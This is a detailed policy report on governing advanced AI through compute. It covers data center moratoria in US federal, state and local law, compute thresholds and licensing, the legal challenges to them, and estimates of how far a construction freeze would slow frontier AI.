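# Data center moratoria, compute thresholds and model licensing as ways to govern advanced AI

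## At which points can a government control the computing behind AI?

Companies build and run advanced AI models in data centers, large buildings that hold thousands of specialized chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. Training a model, during which it learns from data, can take months, and serving the finished model to customers then takes a great deal more computing. This computing power, which researchers call compute, depends on chips, electricity and land, so a government that wants to slow advanced AI or have some say over it can act on those physical inputs.

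Governments can choose among several kinds of rule. A data center moratorium is a temporary legal ban on building, expanding, permitting or connecting data centers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer takes on legal duties. A capability threshold instead triggers duties when a model shows a measured ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws unaided. A reporting rule requires a company to tell a government or the public about a model, an incident or a facility, but not to ask permission. Licensing forbids training, releasing or using a model until an authority approves. A compute cap limits the operations or hardware an actor may use, including hardware it already has. These rules apply at different stages in the making of a model, so they are not simply milder and harsher versions of one policy, and a harsh rule at one stage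 can leave the next stage unaffected.

### Two sources of the word "pause"

A moratorium is a tool of local land-use law. A town or county facing a kind of development that it did not anticipate in its zoning code can temporarily stop issuing permits while it writes new rules. Local governments that have done this to data centers have usually been worried about the load on the grid and the water needed for cooling. Household bills are another concern. Ostrovsky's guide for the research institute Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, opens with a homeowner who blames AI for a rising bill. A county board can have all of these concerns without any opinion on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

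*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories argued that developers could not understand, predict or reliably control what they were building. They wanted a public and verifiable pause, and a government moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. They defined the limit by how powerful a model was. They gave no figure for computing and did not mention construction, although their longer list of reforms included tracking "large pools of computational capability". They also endorsed an earlier OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of compute used for new models, an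 early version of a compute cap.

Licensing entered the debate in 2023. That October, the Future of Life Institute and the advocacy group Encode Justice published a joint letter in favor of it, and researchers were by then discussing licenses for access to very large amounts of compute. The term "moratorium" now covers both a county's refusal to issue building permits for data centers and a halt to training AI models.

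### From the land to the finished model

To build a data center, a developer needs land, a building permit, often water and air-quality permits, and a source of power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of sites explains that the air permit is usually necessary because backup diesel generators pollute. Even a site with its own power plant will almost always connect to the grid eventually. A data center moratorium applies at this stage and requires little new from the authorities, who withhold approvals that they already have the power to grant. Its weakness is that a permit application reveals much more about generators than about AI. The identity of the building's users is often a commercial secret, and most large data centers housed general-purpose hardware, at least when researchers surveyed the field in 2024.

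A government can also control AI chips, which are processors specialized for doing enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. It can restrict their sale or export, keep a register of them, or cap how many one actor may operate. The company that owns the chips is often not the one that develops the model. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A duty on chip owners would therefore fall on different companies than a duty on model developers, even for the same machine.

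The next point of control is the training run, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers, and training compute is the total number used to produce a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-2 at about 2×10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 at about 2×10^25, ten thousand times more. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5×10^26. Compute thresholds apply to training runs, usually with reporting rules attached, because a developer can estimate the size of a run before starting it. As Belfield points out, people often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release. He describes how a duty to give notice could turn into a requirement for pre-approval, effectively a license, much as regulators approve rocket launches and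 some high-risk biological experiments. He also suggests that governments could make access to the newest chips conditional on compliance.

A compute threshold that counts only the operations used to train a finished model may miss most of the computing a company used to learn how to make it. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of models.

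Once a model exists, testers can measure what it does, so capability thresholds apply at this point, as do licenses that govern release. After release, the model is run to answer questions or carry out tasks, which is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular service produces answers for hundreds of millions of people. Based on reported figures, Epoch AI finds that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the other half for research and training. A limit on all data center capacity therefore restricts the use of today's models as well as the development of new ones.

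### Why compute and not data or ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for governing AI through its hardware. Its nineteen co-authors, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, defended a two-part claim about feasibility but did not agree on which controls would be desirable.

Part of the case for controlling compute is its importance to AI development. In the thirteen years after 2010, the training compute of notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million overall. Chip performance per dollar improved far more slowly, so most of that growth came from companies buying more chips. They kept buying because of scaling laws, the pattern in which a model's average error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. Sastry and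 colleagues write that these laws predict performance on particular tasks less reliably, which is one reason they treat training compute as a rough proxy for capability and risk.

Compute is also easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models. Anyone can copy those at almost no cost, and attempts to restrict them can fail, as the US government's attempt to restrict the RSA encryption method did in the 1970s. A chip is a physical object, and while one actor uses its capacity, nobody else can. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make compute governable: an authority can detect it, deny access to it and count it, and a small number of firms control its supply. Evidence since 2024 supports all four, to different degrees.

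Large AI computing clusters are hard to hide because they draw so much power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Epoch AI finds data centers by looking in satellite images for cooling fans, rows of generators and substations, and it located an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi, partly by recognizing the shape of the buildings. In December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. A government should do better, at least on its own territory, because Epoch AI's researchers concentrate on the biggest sites and have no power to inspect them. Smaller sites are harder to find, and satellite images do not show which model is inside a building.

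Whoever holds a chip can deny access to it by simply disconnecting the user. Denying chips to another country is harder because they can be smuggled. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, a common unit for comparing different chips.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Still, Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts China's share of the AI compute sold worldwide since 2022 at about 10%, against 72% for the United States. Export controls are surely not the only reason for that gap, but they have probably contributed to it.

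Training compute is easy to count in principle because chips have published specifications, but governments have mostly relied on the figures developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check those figures. Cloud companies keep billing records of chip-hours and power draw that could be used for such a check, and software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when customers cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested that software against customers who disguise their work.

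Concentration of supply is the most striking of the four. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, and three companies produce most of the specialized memory. Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade, where each item under international supplier controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI chip chain have between one and three. This concentration may not last. According to Epoch AI, Huawei, which the export controls cut off from TSMC, already accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025 through its own manufacturing chain.

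Governments regulate most products at the point of use, and could treat AI the same way. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on use as well, but doubt that they would be enough for the gravest risks. Running a single copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips, far too few to find, and thieves can steal a model that its developer never released. Some harms can also occur far from where the model runs. For example, once a design for a new pathogen has been written down, using it requires no data center. The same reasoning weakens the case for compute governance once a dangerous model has been released or stolen, or once developers can build one with little compute. Sastry and colleagues concede both points, and their case is strongest for the largest training runs.

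### From megawatts to FLOP

Moratoria tend to define their targets in megawatts and compute thresholds in FLOP (floating-point operations), so comparing them requires a conversion. A megawatt, or a million watts, measures how fast a site uses electricity, while FLOP per second measures how fast its chips calculate. Training compute is the total number of operations, so it depends on both the chips' speed and how long they run.

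A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would begin to treat a facility as an AI data center at 20 megawatts. A site that size, filled with H100 chips, could perform 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about three weeks. Reaching 10^26, the figure that American rules have used, would take about seven months. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to the Nvidia figure that Sastry and colleagues use, or about 1.28 per chip. Epoch AI estimates that switches and other shared equipment add 14%, which brings the total to roughly 1.4 or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so the site could power about 14,000 chips. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. This calculation assumes that they achieve 40% of that rate, though real runs vary. The site then delivers 14,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 5.6×10^18 FLOP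 per second, and reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 1.8 million seconds.

Those are older chips working in an older number format. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which roughly double the speed of an H100. Newer chips also do more computing per watt. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s in 824 megawatts. At that ratio, 20 megawatts would support the equivalent of about 24,700 H100s.

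| Hardware in 20 MW | Number format | FLOP per second at 40% | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 H100s | 16-bit | 5.6×10^18 | 3 weeks | 7 months |
| 14,000 H100s | 8-bit | 1.1×10^19 | 10 days | 3½ months |
| Chips at Abilene's density | 8-bit | 2.0×10^19 | 6 days | 2 months |

These figures assume that all 20 megawatts go to computing equipment. If the 20 megawatts must also cover cooling, lighting and electrical losses, training times grow by 20% to 40%, depending on the building's efficiency. Even then, a site at the bill's lower limit could produce a model above either threshold within a year if one developer used the whole site for a single run. Matching Grok 4 would take the same site about ten months on current chips, and a company racing its competitors would look for a larger site.

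### What exists and what is still to come

The whole Abilene site is bigger and already exists. On the same assumptions, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about a day and a half and match the compute used to train Grok 4 in a week. A moratorium on new construction would not affect this site. It restricts the capacity that companies add each month or year, which economists would call a flow, but not the chips already in place, which they would call a stock.

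In late November 2026, Epoch AI's database held 96 AI data centers with 15.1 gigawatts (15,100 megawatts) of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At such rates, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes, the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the computing power in service, even if no chip ever wears out. OpenAI's capacity, for example, grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. People who favor a construction ban can fairly say that most of the compute that will exist in two years has not been built yet. Their critics can fairly answer that there is already enough to train models larger than any on record.

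A company barred from building new data centers can still replace the chips in its existing ones. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100, from 2020, so the same number of megawatts supports more computation after each upgrade. To restrict the chips now running in Abilene, or their replacements, a government would need to regulate the chips themselves or what their operators may do with them.

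## What do data center moratoria actually prohibit?

American governments adopted or proposed dozens of data center moratoria in 2026, and these work quite differently from one another. The federal bill would stop construction itself. Most state and local moratoria only stop officials from granting particular permits, so a builder who doesn't need those permits can still build. Some moratoria expire on a fixed date, and others expire when an agency finishes a study. None of the five measures in this table limits the size of a training run.

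| Measure | Size of site | What it stops | What ends it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill | Any size if used for AI "at scale"; otherwise over 20 MW | Construction and upgrading | Another act of Congress | Proposed |
| New York executive order | 50 MW or more | Some state environmental permits | Completion of a state study | In force |
| Maine L.D. 307 | 20 MW or more | State and local approvals | November 1, 2027 | Vetoed |
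| Texas grid pause | 75 MW or more | Permission to draw power from the main grid | A decision by the grid's operator and regulator | Apparently in force |
| San Francisco ordinance | Any size | City approvals | October 2027, unless the city extends it | In force |

### The federal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would impose the broadest of these bans. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House on June 24, according to *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a guide for developers from the law firm WilmerHale. The act is the only measure in the table with AI safety among its stated aims. Its findings quote technology executives on mass unemployment, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity,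 and the 2023 letter that called for a pause in training.

A site can count as an "artificial intelligence data center" because of its use or its equipment. It qualifies by use if someone develops or runs AI models there "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. The bill sets no minimum size for these sites. A site qualifies by equipment if its capacity exceeds 20 megawatts and it can either deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack (the cabinet that holds the machines) or cool its hardware with liquid, whether piped to individual components or in a bath. The ban would cover a site with that equipment even if no AI ever ran there. Adjoining sites under common control count as one, so a developer could not avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a large project into small neighboring buildings.

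Read literally, this definition also covers data centers that have little to do with AI. A liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting would count if the site's capacity were above 20 megawatts, and so would a cryptocurrency mine of that size that submerges its machines in liquid. A cloud company could bring a large mixed site under the ban by installing a few dense racks, because the bill sets no minimum share for them. The test based on use has a similar problem, because AI need not be the site's main activity.

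Still, the equipment test separates AI hardware from ordinary cloud hardware better than the objection implies. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one rack draw just over 20 kilowatts, while racks of ordinary web and storage servers usually draw much less. An air-cooled cloud site with only ordinary racks would not meet the equipment test even at 100 megawatts. Sanders also had good reason not to rely on use alone, because an owner could declare one use when applying for permits and switch later, whereas an inspector can check the wiring and cooling pipes. The objection is a good reason to exempt research machines, or to require that dense racks make up a minimum share of a site, but a weaker reason to drop the test. The same complaint applies more strongly to the Maine and San Francisco measures, since their definitions cover data centers of every kind.

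Under the bill, construction or upgrading of the sites it covers may not "commence or proceed". The word "proceed" would halt projects already under way, with no exception for nearly finished buildings. The bill does not define "upgrading", but its definition of a data center includes equipment and server racks, so replacing old chips with faster ones would plausibly count. The ban would then prevent owners from getting more computing out of the same building, which a ban on construction alone would allow. However, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), the announcement of the House bill, describes a ban on new construction and on the "expansion" of existing sites, which is narrower than a ban on upgrading. A court would probably have to decide whether a company could replace a failed chip with a newer model.

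The ban would last until Congress passed laws that meet a long list of conditions:

- The federal government must review and approve AI products before their release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers must share in the economic gains from AI, through policies that prevent job displacement and spread the companies' wealth.
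- Any data center that a company builds or upgrades afterwards must not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. It must create union jobs and receive no government subsidy, and the affected communities must have the power to reject it.
- One of the new laws must expressly end the moratorium.

No statute could guarantee some of these outcomes, such as an end to job displacement by AI. In practice the last condition would determine when the ban ends, since Congress would decide for itself when it had done enough. A later Congress could also ignore the list and repeal the ban by an ordinary law, because one Congress cannot bind the next. The list is therefore closer to a statement of what Sanders wants in exchange for new data centers than to a binding legal constraint. The ban would get most of its force from keeping construction frozen if Congress does nothing.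 Congress has so far lacked the majorities to pass the laws he asks for, but his bill would give the industry a strong reason to help find those majorities.

While the ban lasted, the Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's energy and water use, emissions, noise, jobs, wages and financing, among other things. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. The bill sets no fines or other penalties, so the government would probably have to ask a court to stop a builder who ignored the ban. The reports would not have to include the number or type of chips, the names of the developers using them or the training runs they carry out. An analyst could estimate a site's computing power from its energy use, but could not tell from these reports whether anyone there was training a frontier model.

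The bill also does not restrict training on existing machines. A company could move chips from serving customers to training without changing the buildings. AI products would need approval only at release, and only after Congress passed a law requiring it, so a developer could train a model and use it internally without approval. A separate clause would restrict exports of computing hardware, but domestically the bill governs buildings and the equipment inside them.

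### New York, Maine and Texas

New York became the first state with a statewide moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, 2026. The order directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing discretionary permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, but it does not ban construction, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). A permit is discretionary if officials use their judgment in deciding whether to grant it. The order does not affect ministerial permits, which officials must grant to anyone who meets fixed requirements, or local zoning and building permits. It also exempts facilities that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

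A project that needs only local approvals could therefore go ahead, but few large data centers may qualify, because they usually need an air permit and often need state approval for their water use or their effect on wetlands. The order is likely to delay most of the biggest projects that had not finished their state paperwork by July 14. Projects that already had their permits can still build.

New York's pause has no fixed deadline, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out. News reports and some law firms describe it as lasting one year, a figure that comes from Hochul. The pause ends when the state's Department of Public Service completes a study of the industry's effects on energy demand, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. The department must also hold a technical conference on grid connections by the end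 of 2026 and publish a white paper by February 12, 2027, but neither ends the pause. The scale of demand helps explain the order. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that data centers and other large users had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts to the state's grid by May, with more than 8 gigawatts of that requested in 2025 alone.

The New York legislature had passed a stricter bill on June 4, which Hochul had not signed when she issued her order. It would have barred the same department for one year from granting permits to new data centers of 20 megawatts or more. According to National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*, the bill would have exempted projects that had begun construction and given the department 18 months to write its environmental report. The moratorium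 could have expired six months before the department finished the report meant to inform the permanent rules. Hochul's order avoids that problem by tying the pause to the study, but a slow agency can now prolong the pause indefinitely.

Her 50-megawatt threshold is reasonable for a policy about the electric grid but a poor guide to a site's importance for AI. With as much computing power per megawatt as OpenAI's Abilene site, 49 megawatts of computing equipment would perform 10^26 FLOP in about three and a half weeks.

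Maine came close to a more complete ban. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have forbidden state agencies and municipalities to accept applications or issue approvals for data centers of 20 megawatts or more before November 1, 2027. New York, by contrast, left municipalities free to approve them. Maine's ban would have expired without a further vote. In the meantime, a new council would have studied how to protect electricity customers, keep the grid reliable, limit environmental damage and still allow "appropriately sited economic development". Its report would have been due by February 1, 2027, nine months before the ban expired, to give legislators time to act on its advice.

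Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed the moratorium bill, L.D. 307, on April 24, 2026. In her veto message (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026), she called a moratorium "appropriate" given the effects of large data centers on the environment and electricity rates elsewhere. But she objected that the bill did not exempt a $550 million data center project in the town of Jay, on the site of a paper mill that had closed in 2023, and wrote that she would have signed it with that exemption. The project's developers promised more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The House then voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, well short of the two-thirds it needed (Budion, 2026).

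Texas officials halted environmental permits for data centers and grid approvals for large ones. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, to audit the data centers seeking a connection. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) gives grid reliability as the main reason. The auditors also had to ask each project about its subsidies, water supply, noise controls and owners, though not about the AI work it would do. ERCOT responded the same day by suspending its first group study of large power users and its approvals to switch on data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centers, according to the trade publication DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending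 ERCOT audit*.

Only the halt on environmental permits has clearly ended. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the environmental agency was issuing permits again by November 16, but it found no public sign by November 28 that ERCOT had lifted the pause on the grid. A developer could therefore get a permit to build and still have no power. ERCOT's audit reports were due on December 10, and the Public Utility Commission was due to meet on December 17.

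That pause has large exceptions. KERA News' *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists three: sites under construction that already had approval to connect, sites that generate their own power and need no connection, and sites in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. A company with its own gas plant could keep building, although it may want a grid connection later.

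Texas has also delayed less computing than the headline figures suggest. The queue held requests for more than 474 gigawatts in August, over five times the grid's record peak demand, and about 90% of the projects were data centers. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it put 204 projects totaling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects totaling 302.2 gigawatts from the study. The chair of the Public Utility Commission had said in June that much of the load would never come to Texas. Developers often file requests for several sites and build on only some of them, so the number of paused requests is a poor measure of how many data centers a pause prevents.

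### City and county pauses

Local moratoria are the most numerous and the hardest to count. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 5, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (LAist, 2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans in California between June and late October, but that figure includes proposals as well as measures that had passed. There is no reliable national total, and any total would be hard to interpret because some towns have banned data centers that no one was planning to build there.

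On October 6, 2026, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 11 to 0 for a 45-day moratorium on data centers, and the mayor signed it on October 16, according to Legal 500's *Pause Or Playbook* (2026). The ordinance has no minimum size and forbids the city to approve any new data center, or any expansion that adds capacity to an existing one. It exempts server rooms that only support another business in the same building, and repairs that do not increase a facility's size or capacity. On November 17 the supervisors extended the ban to about a year, as reported in World Journal's *金山新建資料中心禁令延長至1年 對AI產業嚴厲打擊* (in Chinese). The city had no pending applications at the time, so the ban has probably delayed very little computing so far, although developers had explored two possible sites over the summer.

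Oakland's council passed a broader 45-day ban on the same day as San Francisco's first vote. It covers pending applications as well as permits and licenses to operate a data center, so it could affect an existing site when a city permit comes up for renewal. Of all these measures, it comes closest to restricting computing already in place, but only through permits that have nothing to do with AI. The council has since extended the ban to October 2027, according to KALW's *Bay Area cities extend or pass new moratoriums on data centers* (2026).

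San Diego's council unanimously approved a 45-day moratorium on October 27 in response to a plan for a 400-megawatt data center on Navy-owned land (KPBS, *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Cities generally cannot apply their zoning to federal land, so the moratorium may cover every data center except that one. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 30, 2027 (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026), while Denton, Texas, approved a 90-day pause (CBS News, *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*). The most consequential local vote for the industry may be the one in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers. Its board voted in September to pause new applications, as DCD reported.

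Local governments mostly give the same reasons as the states. Denton cited utility costs, environmental effects and grid reliability, and San Diego added land and infrastructure. Residents sometimes have wider concerns. CBS News' *San Francisco, Oakland approve 45-day moratoriums on data centers* reports that speakers at the Bay Area votes in October complained about the small number of permanent jobs and the wealth of technology billionaires, and that one Oakland campaigner said "the future we're being sold is really bad". San Francisco's supervisors mentioned AI in their findings, but only to argue that zoning rules more than 20 years old needed review.

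The rules a city writes during a pause may matter more to developers than the pause itself. WilmerHale observes that many local governments lift their moratoria once they have permanent standards for noise, water use and distance from homes. San Jose drafted such standards for sites drawing 20 megawatts or more without pausing first, although in November its mayor and four council members also proposed a temporary pause. Clear standards may make a city easier to build in than it was before.

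### Legal authority and lawsuits

States have the power to control land use and pass some of it on to cities and counties. How much they pass on varies, so a moratorium can fail simply because the local government lacks the authority to adopt it. Hill County was the first county in Texas to adopt one. The developer RCM Hill sued it for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no zoning authority. The county commissioners rescinded the moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and the developer dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees. No judge ruled on the argument, and a rural county might well back down from a claim of that size whatever its merits. Denton is a city, so its moratorium does not have the same weakness.

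California law gives cities clearer authority but limits how they use it. San Francisco and Oakland relied on a state statute that allows a 45-day emergency ban, which can be extended to a total of two years. In a challenge to Imperial County's moratorium, the developer of what would be the state's largest data center argues that an emergency ban requires a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and that opposition from residents is not such a threat. At a hearing on July 28, the court pressed the county to say what irreparable harm its moratorium was preventing. If the developer's argument succeeds, San Francisco could have trouble defending its ban against a lawsuit from someone who wants to build there, because it extended the ban when nobody had applied to build.

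Other developers argue that they acquired a legal right to build, called a vested right, before the moratorium began. ECO TIP West claims to have spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center in Chatham County, North Carolina, after the county confirmed in a zoning permit that the land could be used for one. If courts accept such claims, local moratoria will mostly stop projects at an early stage and allow the ones closest to completion to go ahead.

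New York's order also raises legal questions because the governor acted without the legislature. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists several that are unsettled, including whether she has the authority to suspend permit processing and whether her order amounts to a new regulation that should have gone through formal rulemaking. Signing the legislature's bill would have removed any doubt about her authority to act alone.

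Congress has no general power over local land use, so a federal moratorium would most likely rely on its constitutional power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce. Data centers are a strong case for that power because they sell computing across state lines and use imported chips. Sanders' bill also bans construction directly instead of ordering county officials to withhold permits, which matters because the Supreme Court does not allow Congress to force state and local officials to run a federal program. A valid federal ban would override any state or local permit, so the disputes about county zoning powers and emergency findings would no longer matter.

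Owners could still demand compensation. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and restricting how land is used can sometimes count as a taking. WilmerHale expects developers to make this argument against state and local moratoria, and to claim that moratoria interfere with interstate trade or conflict with federal law. The takings argument would probably be stronger against the federal bill than against a 45-day pause in San Diego, because the bill would stop half-built projects and has no end date. But a court might reject it, since the owners would keep their land and could use it in other ways.

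## How much would a construction freeze slow frontier AI?

A construction ban that survived these lawsuits would slow frontier AI only to the extent that progress depends on new data centers. Some progress comes from developers learning to reach the same capability with less computing. Researchers call this gain algorithmic efficiency, although much of it may come from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* multiplies the gain by physical training compute to get "effective compute". If a developer's methods become three times as efficient, its existing machines can do work that would once have needed three times as many. A freeze would directly limit physical compute, so how much it slowed AI would depend heavily on how fast efficiency grew in the meantime.

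### Effective compute with and without new buildings

Physical compute is the easier of the two to measure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. Companies achieved this by using more chips, buying better ones and training for longer.

Estimates of efficiency growth vary far more. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, but Epoch AI now gives a 95% range of 1.5 to 64 for that figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives sixfold, with a range of two to 50 across families of models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also gives threefold, but bases it on the falling price of running models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's essay offers a guess of tenfold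 and says that anything from two to 50 would not be surprising.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, including levels that another developer reached first. A company that is catching up can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. This greatly reduces the compute needed to match an existing capability, but it does little to help the leading developer go further. The lower estimates are therefore more useful for judging how a freeze would affect the frontier.

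If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and a 1,000-fold gain takes about 2.6 years. If physical compute stops growing but efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, the same gain takes 6.3 years. In general, the time in years is the natural log of 1,000 divided by the sum of the natural logs of the two annual growth factors.

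| Efficiency gain per year | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute frozen | Buildings frozen, chips replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.6 years | 6.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 6× | 2.0 years | 3.9 years | 3.4 years |
| 10× | 1.8 years | 3.0 years | 2.7 years |

If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a complete freeze adds less than two years to the time needed for a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute, compared with 3.7 years if efficiency grows threefold. A one-year freeze leaves physical compute at a fifth of what it would have been. With threefold efficiency growth, a developer's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year after the freeze, so making up the difference takes about seven months. With sixfold growth, it takes a little under six months.

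These figures may overstate the effect of a freeze, because fivefold growth might not have continued without one. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a limit that developers will probably reach around 2027. Spending may also limit growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the industry spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers, and calculates that this spending will eventually have to more than double every year for the leading developers to keep quadrupling their compute. If physical compute would have grown only threefold a year, a freeze would delay the 1,000-fold gain by 3.1 years instead of 3.7.

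The calculation also assumes that a freeze takes hold at once and that companies have no spare capacity to move into training. Both assumptions make a freeze look stronger than it would be. It also assumes that efficiency improves just as quickly when compute is scarce, which probably makes a freeze look weaker than it would be. Finally, it treats effective compute as a stand-in for capability, although recent models also do better when they use more computing on each answer.

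### How long before a freeze takes hold

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes 2.1 years to build. The operator must then install the chips, which took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. A developer then needs months to train a model before anyone can use it.

A ban on new permits that began in January 2027 would therefore remove little gigawatt-scale capacity before early 2029, and the first model it might prevent would have appeared later that year. The ban would affect smaller sites earlier because they could open sooner. Meanwhile, capacity would keep growing as companies finished projects that already had permits. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site, for example, to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice as many as Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center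 known today.

Sanders' bill would take effect much faster than the state and local measures because it halts projects already under way, including any site due to open the following month. For anyone who wants to slow AI soon, this is the most important difference between them. A year-long permit pause, such as San Francisco's, could expire before it affected the computing available for training.

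### Spare capacity in the existing data centers

Companies could also put faster chips in their existing data centers. At Nvidia's recent pace of improvement, this would give them about 1.3 times as much computation per watt each year. The last column of the table adds that improvement to the frozen case, which shortens the wait for a 1,000-fold gain by more than a year if efficiency grows threefold. The upgrades would be expensive, but companies could pay for them with the money they had planned to spend on buildings. A ban on "upgrading", as in Sanders' bill, might prevent this.

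Even without new chips, a developer could devote more of its computing to its largest training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' research compute budgets went to the final training of released models. For OpenAI in 2024, it was 9.6% of about $5 billion. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

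A company that raised its largest training run from 10% to 40% of its compute would make that run four times as big. When training compute grows fivefold a year, a fourfold increase normally takes about ten months (ln 4 / ln 5 = 0.86 years), so this reallocation would offset about ten months of lost growth.

It is hard to estimate how large such a shift could be. Denain and Wu measured spending, and experiments often leave chips idle, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. But their percentages cover all of a company's released models, so the largest single run had a smaller share. There is certainly some room for a shift. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* notes that OpenAI's research compute had become large relative to its training runs, which left room for later runs to grow.

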